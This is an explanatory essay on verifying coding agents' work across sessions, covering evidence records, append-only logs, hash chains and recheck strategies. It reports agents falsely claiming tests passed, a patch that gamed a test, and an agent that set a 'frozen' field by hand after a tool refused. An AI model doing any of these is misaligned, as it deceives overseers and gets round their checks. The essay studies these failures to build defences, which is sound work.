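A harness can enforce the rule instead. Anthropic recommends using a hook, a small program that the harness runs at set moments, to block edits to test files while an agent fixes a bug. The developer has the agent write a test that fails because of the bug, commits the test, and then has the agent make it pass without changing it. A hook that covers only the editing tool might not block a shell command that overwrites the file. Teams that don't use a hook, or don't fully trust it, can review each bug fix and reject any that changes a test.

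The strongest arrangement puts the tests where the agent can't write to them, and perhaps can't read them either. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, did this with four coding agents on 20 small projects. Each agent ran under a user account without access to the hidden tests, and a search of 807 step records found no case of an agent reading them. With a one-page rules file in the project, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed. In those steps, the tests it had written itself had passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

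Hidden tests can also be wrong. Codex CLI had followed a line in the rules file that called for an extra safeguard against duplicate requests, while Dhuri's tests reflected another line that required agents to follow the task exactly. The other three agents read the file as Dhuri did. If the booking app's developers keep a login test out of the agents' reach, they need to state clearly what login should do, and someone has to update the test when the design changes.

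## Examining the evidence behind completion claims

Session 12 found the login fault by using the app, but it doesn't have time to try all 31 features that the notes list as done. It is faster to check what earlier sessions tested before they wrote "done". A later session can read a saved test result in seconds. Without one, it has only the earlier agent's claim to rely on, and more than a third of the work reports that Yang and colleagues sampled contained at least one unfaithful claim.

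### A claim counts only with a record

Some teams have turned this check into a rule: a completion claim counts only if an evidence record supports it. An evidence record is a stored account of a check, with the command, its result, the version of the work it ran on and what it covered. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, give a formal version of the rule, which they use for the agents that help build a commercial design product called MewDesign. A task can close only if, for every required claim q, there is a record e with

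e.claim = q, e.version = H and e.result = pass,

where H is the current version of the code. A passing login test therefore can't support a claim about refunds, and a result from last week's code doesn't count for today's.

In the booking app, "Refunds work" is one of the few entries that come with a record. Session 7 left this one:

| Field | Content | Why the successor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Refunds work" | To compare with the scope |
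| Version | Commit 4e1c9a2, no uncommitted edits | To see what has changed since |
| Command | `pytest tests/unit/test_refunds.py` | To run the check again |
| Exit code | 0 | To see whether the command reported success |
| Output | Saved file: 3 tests ran, 3 passed | To see what happened in detail |
| Time | 14 October, 16:20; took 0.4 seconds | To place the run in the project's history |
| Environment | Test computer, fake payment service | To see how the conditions differ from real use |
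| Scope | The refund function, called directly | To see what the check left out |

An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, normally zero for success. It isn't enough by itself, since a command that finds no tests can also appear to succeed. The full output matters too, because an excerpt can hide problems. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and style, and kept only a line with the number of files checked and the words "No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this line even when there are problems.

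Ideally, the harness fills in most of the fields. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) describe a tool that records what happened when a command ran, regardless of what the agent writes about it. The tool keeps both failed and successful runs and counts the tests. In one trial, a scripted agent broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the fault with a placeholder, and got a careless reviewer's approval. The tool still rejected the change because fewer tests had run than before. It blocked all nine scripted cheats and accepted all three honest changes, but Tiwari and colleagues designed both the cheats and the defences, and the trials did not use a language model.

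A general log is much weaker evidence for a claim than a record designed to check that claim. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) compares several kinds of evidence for 12 claims about the results of agent evaluations. Final scores, transcripts and general-purpose signed receipts each settled none of the claims. Records designed for the claims settled all 12, and removing any one of 13 groups of fields from these records left at least one claim unsettled.

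### Four questions for the successor

With the records at hand, session 12 can put four questions to each completion claim:

1. Is there a complete record?
2. Does the record match the current version of the work?
3. Does its scope cover the whole claim?
4. Can the session run the check again?

If any answer is no, the agent changes the claim back to "unverified". The feature may still work, but no agent should build on it before testing it.

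An incomplete record should count as no record. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a study of code review by models from different companies, treats an attempt as ineligible if a required field is missing or doesn't match. Even a complete, digitally signed record establishes only what ran. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not make the contents true or complete.

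The first question is enough to mark "All tests pass" as "unverified" again, because session 9 recorded the claim without any evidence. Session 12 could have concluded this without reading the Git history or trying to log in, although it would not have learned that login was broken.

**Does the evidence match the current version?** Pang and colleagues discard old evidence after every new commit. In one case from their project, an agent recorded at 14:16 that a change was running correctly on the test system. At 14:59 a code review led to a new commit, which cancelled both the evidence and the approval. When another agent inspected the replacement an hour later, the passing automatic test results were still from an earlier state of the project, so the agent stopped instead of reusing them. This is a single episode at one company. Pang and colleagues analysed it themselves and did not compare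 the rule with any other way of working.

The rule is safe, but even a harmless commit cancels all the evidence. Tiwari and colleagues' tool helps determine which evidence a change affects. It computes a hash for each module (roughly, each folder of code), covering the module and everything it depends on, directly or through other modules. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. A record stores the hash, and the claim becomes stale when the module's current hash no longer matches the stored one.

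Hashing each module together with its dependencies can show which completion claims need a new check after an edit. In a test on five public projects, four randomly chosen modules were treated as edited, and the draw was repeated 100 times. On average, 7.9% to 81.9% of claims needed a new check, depending on the project. The lowest figure came from a project with 195 modules, most of which no other module depended on, and the highest came from a project with seven. Hashing each module without its dependencies would have taken less work, but it missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed a new check.

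The tool looks for statements in which one file imports another, so it can miss dependencies that arise only while the program runs. A change at an outside company doesn't alter the hash either, so a matching hash can't rule out error C.

The refund record fails the second question because the payment code reads the settings file that someone changed after session 9. The tests take less than a second, so session 12 runs them again. All three pass, and the new record covers the current version.

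**Does the scope cover the claim?** The new record has the same scope as the old one. The unit test calls the refund function directly and connects it to a fake payment service that always returns "refunded". It doesn't open a page, press the refund button or contact the real payment service. The test is evidence that the refund function handles a successful reply correctly, but a reader would take "Refunds work" to mean that customers get their money back. The claim (error A) is therefore unproven and returns to "unverified". The agent in session 12 hasn't yet discovered that the button moves no money.

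Yang and colleagues found a very similar case in a real project. An agent had repaired a plugin for a coding program and tested its startup with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it, the plugin hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a report should say that startup completed with a mock client but still needs to be checked in the real program.

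Scope takes the most judgement of the four questions. In Pang and colleagues' system, a local test, a successful build, an accepted request to install a new version and a health check each support a different claim. For instance, the server accepting the request doesn't show that the new version is running. The successor should also read the test itself, because an agent that overstates its results may also overstate what its test covered.

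A model can help with this comparison if it is told what to look for. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare work reports with the records of the sessions behind them. When asked only whether a report contained unfaithful claims, the model found 60% of those that human annotators had marked, and 79% of its flags were correct. With a procedure based on the kinds of false claims the researchers had seen before, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The two methods differed in several ways, so the list of false claims may not explain the whole gain.

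**Can the session run the check again?** A check may need a browser tool that the new session lacks, or a test account that has since expired. The rule is harsh in these cases, because an old result can be true even if nobody can repeat it. But rerunning the check is the simplest protection against a record that an agent invented or copied from an earlier entry. If the session can't rerun the check, the next session can still use the record to see what to try once it has the right tools.

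Answering the four questions takes little time, but in a project with few records it leaves nearly everything unverified. The procedure also can't reveal error D, because there is no claim to check.

### Right verdicts with wrong facts

An agent can read a record, reach the right verdict and still describe the evidence wrongly. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, studied this with a more detailed kind of evidence item, which has five parts:

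- h, a hash of the source code under test
- c, the check that someone selected
- p, the phase that the run reached, such as startup or the body of the test
- o, the operation that the claim is about
- w, the witness, meaning the recorded event that counts as proof

The first two parts correspond to the version and command in an ordinary record. The other three help establish whether the check reached the right operation and whether that operation produced the result.

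A test run can break down before it reaches any test. In one of Gao's repair experiments, a model's edit broke a function in the web framework Django that the test program needed in order to start. Neither of the two requested groups of tests ran, yet the model reported that it had fixed the bug. Gao labels such results "unknown" because the tests neither passed nor failed.

In another experiment, two models had to interpret the records of 16 checks from nine groups of tasks. Gao varied whether the records were complete and whether the model also saw the original problem description. Testing both models on every check under all four conditions gave 128 assigned outputs, six of which contained no usable verdict. The other 122 all had the correct verdict, but 16 of them misreported facts, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the evidence supported. The remaining 95 had neither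 problem.

These models gave the correct verdict in all 122 outputs they delivered, but 27 of those outputs (22%) would have put a false fact or an overstated claim into the notes for the next session. A test that scored only verdicts would have missed these errors. The sample is small, and the 128 outputs are not independent because they reuse the same 16 checks.

Models can also wrongly decline to give a verdict when they have the facts they need. In an earlier experiment on 13 groups of tasks, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses under one set of conditions, but gave the correct verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it declined to decide.

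### A test that passes while the operation does nothing

Gao's clearest example of a test that passes but gives misleading evidence is a real bug in Django. Programs often hold their output temporarily and send it later. Calling `flush` sends it immediately, which is useful when a user is waiting for a progress message. Django wraps the output in its own object, and calling `flush` on that object did nothing.

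The official test for this bug writes "Working...", calls `flush`, writes "OK", and then checks whether the underlying output received a flush at any point. Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the two models in the repair experiments, added a flush to the command that writes text. Every write now triggered a flush, so the test passed, but `flush` itself still did nothing. When Gao traced the events during the test, none of the flushes came from the line that called `flush`.

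Gao then wrote a stricter test that writes some text, clears the record of earlier flushes, calls `flush` and checks whether a new flush was recorded. Another test used an output object that accepts text but has no `flush` method, because Django had previously supported such objects.

| Version of the code | Official test | `flush` works by itself | Output without `flush` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | No | Works |
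| Django's official fix | Passes | Yes | Works |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | No | Crashes |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | Yes | Works |

Qwen's patch left the reported fault in place and added a new one, but it passed the additional official tests that Gao had selected in advance. The other model, Devstral Small 2, repaired `flush` properly.

The official test fails on the original code and passes on both patches, so any rule based only on its results must accept both or reject both. When Gao removed the call to `flush` from the test, Django's own fix still passed, apparently because Python also flushes the object when discarding it.

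These results can't establish how often passing tests mislead. The repair experiments comprised 118 attempts on 31 tasks that Gao chose because they suited the question, and the flush example is one patch for one bug. In several other cases, the project's existing tests exposed the bad patch once Gao ran more of them. Running more of the existing tests is therefore a sensible first step for an agent that inherits work. For important claims, the agent can follow Gao's stricter test by clearing the earlier evidence, performing only the operation in question, and looking for its effect.

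### How "unverified" disappears from the notes

The agent in session 12 has now changed "Refunds work" back to "unverified", and the agent in session 13 needs to know that. But notes grow with every session, and when agents shorten them to save space, they often keep a claim but drop the warning attached to it.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested whether warnings survive when notes are shortened. In each note, an agent asserted that an action was authorised but marked the assertion "(UNVERIFIED)". Small open models either summarised the notes or compressed them for storage in an agent's memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether each of 60 summaries and 250 compressed notes still conveyed the warning in any words. A warning counted as lost outright if the text presented the authorisation as a fact. For example, one summary contained an instruction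 to reset the chief executive's password "as per authorization".

The summaries lost the warning outright in 10% to 13% of cases. This range reflects disagreement between the two judges, and nearly all the losses came from the smallest model. For the compressed notes, the loss ranged from 36% to 90% depending on the model. Four models did both jobs:

| Model | Warning lost in summaries | Warning lost in compressed notes |
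|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 36% of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 60% of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 of 12 | 66% of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 90% of 50 |

Llama kept the warning in every summary but lost it in nine out of ten compressed notes. A model that keeps the warning when summarising may therefore still drop it when it has to condense further. Larger models may lose it less often, since the loss in compressed notes fell from 66% to 44% between the smallest and largest Qwen models in the audit. The notes were about permissions, so the rates for claims like "Refunds work" could differ.

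Asking a small model to check the compressed notes may not help. Hu first tried two of the smaller models as judges, and they agreed little better than chance. One of them never labelled a warning as lost.

These results support keeping a claim's status in a structured field attached to the claim, separate from the prose. A program can read that field, copy it unchanged and detect when it is missing, regardless of how a model words its summary. Hu recommends the same for authorisations.

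Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, found that structure helps, but copying helps more. They studied blockers, which are conditions an agent must satisfy before it may act, in simulated office tasks. In one task, an agent had to send a summary about a supplier, but the security team had not approved it. The handoff mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality, and the next agent then asked to send the summary.

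A complete blocker had four fields: the order to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of blockers no longer worked as blockers. The figure fell to 27.8% when the summaries had to preserve the fields, and to zero when the original fields went straight to the next agent. The two kinds of summary also differed in other ways, so the fields may not account for the whole gap. But 27.8% is still a large loss, which suggests that the harness should copy the status directly and never ask a model to rewrite it.

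Sun and colleagues also tested 64 damaged handoffs, with and without repairs, on agents in two setups. Without repairs, the agents recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, they recognised it in 99.2% and never chose a forbidden action. The order to stop mattered most. When the repair left out only that field, the agents recognised the blocker in 40.6% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 7.0%.

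A prompt to check for authorisation also worked well in the short run, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But it left the handoffs as damaged as before, so a later agent without that prompt could make the same mistake. Likewise, session 12 of the booking app has to correct the entry on refunds, not just treat refunds with caution.

Agents may also leave out the status of their work. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks they couldn't finish without outside help, such as repairing files they had no permission to change. The agents could ask a person for help by writing a ticket. An AI judge rated 3,149 tickets and found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, including its edits, what it had verified and what work remained. Chen and colleagues recommend explicitly requesting these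 details on the ticket form.

Anthropic's feature list has a `passes` field that can only be true or false. False could mean that the feature hasn't been built, hasn't been tested, or failed a test, and the field can be true without any supporting record. A better field would separate these cases and link to the evidence. The harness would treat a blank as "unverified" and accept "verified" only with a complete record for the current version. It couldn't determine by itself whether the scope of that record was broad enough.

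With such a field, the refund entry that session 12 leaves would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Feature | Refunds |
| Status | Built, unverified |
| Evidence | Unit test of the refund function with a fake payment service, rerun by session 12 |
| Still to check | Note a test customer's balance in the payment provider's test system, press the refund button, and see whether the balance changes |

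## Reconstructing what happened from an append-only log

The agent in session 12 has checked the claims in the notes, but none of them is about the interrupted migration (error D). To find it, the agent needs a record that doesn't depend on an earlier agent writing it down. An append-only log is such a record. The harness adds an entry whenever something happens, such as a command starting or a file changing, and nobody changes or removes old entries. If a session crashes before the agent writes any notes, the log still contains every entry up to the crash.

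### Replaying the booking app's log

A log records events, so a program has to work out how things stand now by replaying them. It starts with an empty state and applies the entries in order. If e_n is entry number n, S_n is the state after it, and f is the rule for applying an entry, then

S_n = f(S_{n−1}, e_n).

A bank balance works the same way, since anyone can recompute it from the list of deposits and withdrawals. Software engineers call this design event sourcing.

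To find interrupted work, the state only needs to be a list of open operations. A "started" entry puts an operation on the list, and the matching "finished" entry takes it off. Suppose the booking app's harness logs every edit and command like this:

| Entry | Event | Open operations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 812 | Session 10 begins | None |
| 813 | Started: edit `migrate.py` | Edit |
| 814 | Finished: edit `migrate.py` | None |
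| 815 | Started: run `migrate.py` on the live database | Migration |
| 816 | Session 11 begins | Migration |
| 817 | Started: edit the help page | Migration, edit |
| 818 | Finished: edit the help page | Migration |

The migration is still open at the end. Session 10 crashed while running it and left no notes, so session 11 carried on with the help page.

If an operation is open, the harness may have crashed before the command ran, while it was running, or after it finished but before the harness could record that. The log looks the same in each case, so the agent in session 12 queries the database without changing anything. It finds some bookings in the old format and others in the new one, which confirms error D but doesn't settle how to repair the database.

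*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) describes a similar procedure called semantic recovery. After a crash, the agent reads its log to see which code was running, then writes and runs small probes to find out how far that code got. The paper warns that this can't guarantee a clean result, because a model interprets the probes' output.

The replay works only because the harness wrote entry 815 before it ran the command. If it had logged each command only after the command ended, the crash would have left no record of the migration. Databases have long used this method, called write-ahead logging, to complete or undo unfinished changes after a crash. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that agents can't simply copy it, because a database's log entries have a fixed format and describe changes that the database can redo or undo, while an agent can run any code, on outside systems that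 it can't copy or reset. A replay of the booking app's log should therefore recompute the list of open operations without running the commands again, or it might send customers the same emails twice.

### What different systems record and restore

Many projects already have a partial log in Git, which records committed files but not failed commands or changes to a database. *AgentRewind* (2026) adds a record of each model call and tool call, along with the commits just before and after it. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which computes the whole state of a run from its log. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness from Amazon that stores its log in Git. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that moves an agent through phases such as planning, coding and review, with checks between them. *Research-Native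 by Construction* (IdeaHorizon team, 2026) describes AFS, a system for scientific projects that run for tens of hours.

| System | What it records | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Committed files, with dates and messages | Any committed version of the files |
| AgentRewind | Each model and tool call, its result and the commits around it | The files and recorded results up to a chosen call |
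| ActiveGraph | Each event, who or what produced it and which event caused it | The state of the run after any event |
| L3M | Messages, tool calls, results and permission changes | The conversation, and files changed with its file tools |
| StateM | The current phase, earlier phases, check results and evidence files | The phase and the checks still to pass |
| AFS | The conversation after each turn, and the start and end of each run | The conversation, and a list of interrupted runs |

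None of these systems can generally reverse what an agent has done outside the project. For example, L3M can restore an edited file, but it can't undo a web request.

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so ActiveGraph stores every model response and reuses it when the same request comes up in a replay. Nakajima's example run, which researched three companies for an investor, has 671 events, including the results of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A replay can rebuild the run's state without repeating any of those calls.

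Of the five agent systems, L3M has the log most like the booking app's. Only one part of the harness may write to the log, and it stores each entry before the corresponding action begins. If the program is killed at any point, the next start closes whatever was left open in the conversation. But Eisenach and colleagues point out that acting on the outside world and recording the result are still separate steps. A crash between them leaves the same uncertainty as entry 815.

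Qin and colleagues' working hypothesis is that agents lose track of what is finished and what is still pending when they have to work it out from an ever-longer history alone. StateM therefore stores the current phase separately. The hypothesis seems most plausible when a model has to read the log itself, because a program can match "started" and "finished" entries even in a long log.

A stored summary of the current state can also be wrong after a crash. Suppose the booking app's harness kept a small file listing open operations and crashed before adding the migration. An agent that trusted the file would miss the migration. AFS instead finds interrupted runs by scanning for any that started and never ended. This takes longer than reading an index, but a crash might have left the index incomplete.

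Scanning works only if an operation has exactly the same name in its "started" and "finished" entries. In one AFS project, an agent supplied evidence for twelve conditions but put the question number in front of each condition's name. The agent reported 11 of the 12 as fulfilled, but the program that compared the names counted zero. If the booking app's harness used slightly different names in the two entries, a completed migration would look interrupted. It is safer for the harness to give each operation a number and repeat it in both entries.

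Few experiments measure how much a log helps with recovery. In a single-task test by Balakrishnan and colleagues, an agent was slowly computing checksums for many files. A replacement agent read the log, skipped the finished files and continued with code that was 290 times faster. The speedup came from the better code, so the evidence that the log helped is that the replacement didn't repeat any work.

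Benchmark scores for whole harnesses don't settle the question. With StateM, GPT-5.5 solved 92.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 83.1% in a public reference run. On 37 tasks from a later version of the benchmark, L3M succeeded within three attempts 41.7% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Claude Code using the same model. Unlike L3M's instructions, StateM's had been tuned for the benchmark, and the harnesses differ in much more than their logs. Nakajima and the IdeaHorizon team report no benchmark results.

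### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

A log is useful to session 12 only if nobody has edited it since. Calling a file append-only doesn't make it so, and an agent with access to the file could delete entry 815. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses hashes, the short fingerprints that Tiwari and colleagues' tool uses to detect changed code, and works as follows:

1. The harness writes the first entry and computes its hash.
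2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then computes the hash of the second entry, including the copied hash.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so that entry i contains H(e_{i−1}), the hash of the entry before it.
4. To check the log, a program recomputes each hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry.

Suppose the hash of entry 815 begins with 7c1f, and entry 816 stores a copy of that hash. If someone changes "live database" to "test database" in entry 815, its hash changes to, say, b02e and no longer matches the copy. If someone deletes entry 815, the check compares the hash of entry 814 with the copy in entry 816, and those don't match either. Git links its commits in the same way, which is one reason it is a convenient place to store a log.

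A hash chain can't reveal a change to its last entry, because no later entry holds that entry's hash. To measure this gap, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught the change at nine of them. Their recorder for agents' actions also groups events into batches of 100 and repeatedly combines each batch's hashes in pairs until one remains. With these batch hashes, it caught the change at all ten positions.

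A more determined attacker could change an entry and then recompute every hash after it, leaving no mismatches in the chain. Keeping a recent hash where the attacker can't change it defends against this. Agent Flight Recorder can publish its batch hashes on a public blockchain for an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. Publishing them is meant for disputes between organisations that don't trust each other's servers. For a company's internal checks, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

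A secret key can also protect the chain, because nobody can compute valid hashes without it. But *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), which tests such a chain, notes that it can't prove the log is unaltered if an attacker controls the key, so the booking app's agents should have no access to the key. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that three common coding tools reload saved transcripts without an integrity check.

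The chain adds little delay. On simulated workloads, Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log. At that rate, recording 10,000 events takes about half a second, while a single model call often takes several seconds. Preparing a batch hash to publish on the blockchain took about 30 milliseconds, but this happens only once per 100 events and can run in the background.

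### Why an unaltered log can still mislead

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. It doesn't show that every event has an entry or that the entries are accurate.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from what their recorder guarantees. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it, and the chain has no gap because the hashes link only what the recorder received. In the booking app, a developer might have started the migration from a terminal outside the harness. Session 12 would then replay an intact log and find no unfinished operations. The database might have its own record of the commands it received, so it is worth comparing the log with that record when the harness isn't the only way into a system.

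Where the harness keeps the log also affects how complete it is. In an early version of its hosted service for agents, Anthropic ran the harness, the tools and the session log in one container, a sealed-off environment on a server, so when a container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then moved the log outside the container, so a new harness can fetch it after a crash and continue from the last event.

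*ESAA* (2026) goes further and treats the log, not the current files, as the source of truth about a project. This works as long as every change goes through the log. Developers can edit the booking app directly, so if the log and the database disagree, session 12 should rely on the database for the current state and use the log to work out how it came about.

Even a complete and unaltered log can contain false statements. When the agent in session 7 wrote "Refunds work", the harness may have stored the sentence exactly as the agent produced it, with the correct time and a valid hash. The entry is good evidence that the agent made the claim, but the claim is false because the refund button moves no money.

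It helps to know who produced each part of an entry. Agent Flight Recorder stores the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the observed effect in separate fields, and leaves out the model's reasoning. StateM distinguishes checks the harness runs itself from checklists in which the agent only confirms that it has done something. A result recorded by the harness is better evidence than an agent's message, but it can also mislead. In the booking app, the refund page returns "success", so a harness that recorded this reply accurately would still give the wrong impression about the money.

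An agent may also record a step that never happened. In one AFS project, an agent asked a tool to freeze a manuscript as final. The tool refused because a review still called for revisions. The agent then saved the manuscript again with the field `frozen: true`, and wrote in the record that it had done so because the tool had refused. A successor that checked only this field would have wrongly concluded that the manuscript was final. A real freeze also creates a timestamp and copies the file to a separate folder, and both were missing. AFS now rejects any attempt to set the field by hand.

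### Storage, reading time and deletion

Agent Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, so a million events would take about half a gigabyte. That figure excludes the full event content, which the recorder stores separately in encrypted mode. This content is usually much larger because it can include whole files, long command outputs and every model response. ActiveGraph needs the responses for replay, and its storage grows with the size of the run.

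*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports search times for an append-only log of 50,000 lines. Searching from the beginning took 676 milliseconds to find the oldest record and 164 to find a new one. Searching backwards from the end, and stopping at the first match, took 228 milliseconds for the oldest record and less than one for a new one. Backward reading therefore helps an agent find the latest test result, but an unfinished operation could be anywhere in the log.

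These delays are short for a program, but a model can't read 50,000 entries at once. Anthropic's service lets the harness request a slice of the log, such as the events just before a failure. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a shared log for several coding agents, gives a new agent a compact view of the current state and lets it page through the full history. Its one reported case study covers 570 events in a single project.

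Separate fields also make the search more precise. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for a particular safety check using related words, only one of the 79 matches was correct. A search of the matching field in the structured log returned only correct results. They chose the questions and simulated the incidents themselves, so real searches may show a smaller difference.

For very long logs, a program can save the computed state at some point and replay only the entries that came later. Nakajima's system doesn't do this yet, so it would replay a run of a million events in full. In the booking app, session 12 could save the list of open operations after entry 818, and session 13 would start from there. But a saved state can be wrong, like the index that AFS doesn't rely on. *ESAA-Conversational* suggests that future versions check for this by rebuilding the state from the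 full log and comparing hashes.

Keeping every log entry can conflict with a duty to delete. The booking app's log probably contains customers' names, because they appear in the output of commands. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can often require a company to erase their personal data. If the developers delete a log entry, they break the hash chain, and a legitimate deletion looks the same as tampering.

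Agent Flight Recorder avoids this problem by keeping personal data out of the chain. The log holds only hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool's name, while the recorder encrypts the full content and stores it elsewhere. Destroying the encryption key makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. To erase a single event, the operator has to destroy the event's key and either destroy the key for its batch or replace the batch key in a way that keeps the other events readable. Otherwise, the recorder can use the batch key to derive the event's key again.

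Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data, and whether the remaining facts still point to a person. While the GDPR can require operators to erase personal data, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Ding and colleagues also warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. If an earlier session copied a customer's name from the log into the progress notes, someone has to remove it there as well.

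## Choosing what to recheck and how often

The agent in session 12 knows that login is broken, that nobody has shown that refunds work, and that the database is half-converted. It hasn't looked at most of the other features recorded as done, and the notes also contain warnings and setup instructions. If it took five minutes to try each feature in a browser, trying all 31 would take more than two and a half hours. That could easily use as many tokens as successors saved by using notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment.

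Every check uses tokens that the agent could spend on the work itself. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that hand work to one another, gives each step a fixed token budget. After a handoff, that budget has to cover the summary, the new agent's work, the check and one retry. Even a check that finds many errors is therefore worthwhile only if the step fails less often with it than it would if the agent had spent the same tokens on the work.

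So a session has to choose, and agents can choose badly when they have few checks to spend.

### Six memories and two checks

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Kazuki Nakayashiki, August 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. In the study, agents planned marketing for an invented software company. Each agent inherited six one-line memories about past experiments, each linked to an archived record, but could see only two of the six records.

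According to one memory, discounts had brought in 31% more new accounts, but renewals had fallen by 12 points and the company shouldn't repeat the offer. In half the episodes, this warning still held. In the other half, a later analysis had traced the fall in renewals to a calculation error, and the company had approved discounts again. Nobody had updated the memory, but anyone who requested the old record also received the new one. An agent couldn't tell which situation it was in without requesting the record.

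Each episode had two steps. On day 76 of the story, the agent named the memories it wanted to check and the action it intended to take. On day 79, it received the records, learned that a competitor had cut prices again, and chose one of five actions. The competitor's price cut made a discount tempting, so the old warning was now relevant.

Nakayashiki ran 1,800 episodes with six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and repeated them with new wording. The agents checked the warning in 20.1% of episodes in the first run and 23.1% in the second. Checking two memories at random would have included the warning in 33.3% of episodes. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with a neutral remark, the agents checked the same memory in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes. An explicit prohibition evidently made the agents much less likely to check the memory that contained it.

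The study doesn't establish why. Earlier work by Nakayashiki found that agents mostly check the memories that support a plan they already have. That could explain the result, because no agent that saw the outdated warning initially planned to offer a discount.

When the warning was out of date and the agents chose their own checks, they followed it in 77.3% of episodes in the first run and 74.7% in the second. The figure was also 74.7% in another scenario, about choosing a supplier. The mistake was in what the agents chose to check, since those that saw the correction readily accepted it. In the first run, all 32 agents that requested the record acted on the new version, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't.

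### Redirecting one of the two checks

Nakayashiki then had the software replace one of the agent's two choices with the record behind the warning, so the agent still received two records. The table shows how often the agent's decision matched the current record when the warning was out of date.

| Run | Agent chose both checks | One check redirected | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
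| First run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 74.0 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 72.7 |
| Supplier scenario | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 61.3 |
| Supplier scenario, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 73.3 |
| Repeat with the conditions in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 80.7 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 | 62.0 |

The supplier scenario contained a mistake. The supply contract was due to expire in three days, but the new supplier needed six weeks to start. Some agents saw that the company had lifted its warning about the supplier but still turned the supplier down because of the deadline. After Nakayashiki corrected the sentence with the mistake, the gain rose from 61.3 to 73.3 points.

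Receiving an unrequested record didn't explain the effect. In the mixed-order repeat, some agents received a random record about something else, and their decisions improved by only 7.3 points, which could be chance. When the warning was still true, redirecting a check to the warning changed decisions by no more than two points with the original six models.

Models that would have missed the warning more often gained more from the redirection. In the first run, Claude Opus 5 never checked the warning and gained 88 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 usually checked it and gained 16.

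The redirection worked because Nakayashiki had written the scenario and knew which memory was out of date. A real project couldn't use it, because a developer who knew which of the booking app's notes was out of date would simply correct it. The experiment measures how much worse agents do when they check the wrong things.

Agents missed the warning less often when they had more checks. With one check, the six models checked the warning in 5.3% of episodes. This rose to 17.0% with two checks, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Four random choices out of six would include the warning 66.7% of the time, so the agents did better than chance when they had four checks. They were willing to check the warning but left it until late.

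### A one-sentence rule

One possible remedy is to show agents when the evidence last changed, though a date doesn't show whether the change matters. Nakayashiki added the date of the latest record to each of six memories. Three of them had newer records, including the outdated warning. The agents checked the warning slightly less often than before (15.3% against 19.3%), a difference small enough to be chance. They checked another memory more often, although its newer record only confirmed it.

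A one-sentence instruction telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on an action they are considering worked much better. The instruction didn't identify the outdated memory. Nakayashiki tested it on six memories, three of which contained warnings, and only one of those warnings was out of date.

When agents had two checks, the rule raised the share that reached the outdated warning from 10.0% to 99.7%. Correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150, about the same as when the software redirected a check (149 of 150). A similar instruction to prefer the oldest memories did not help when Nakayashiki tested it with a single check.

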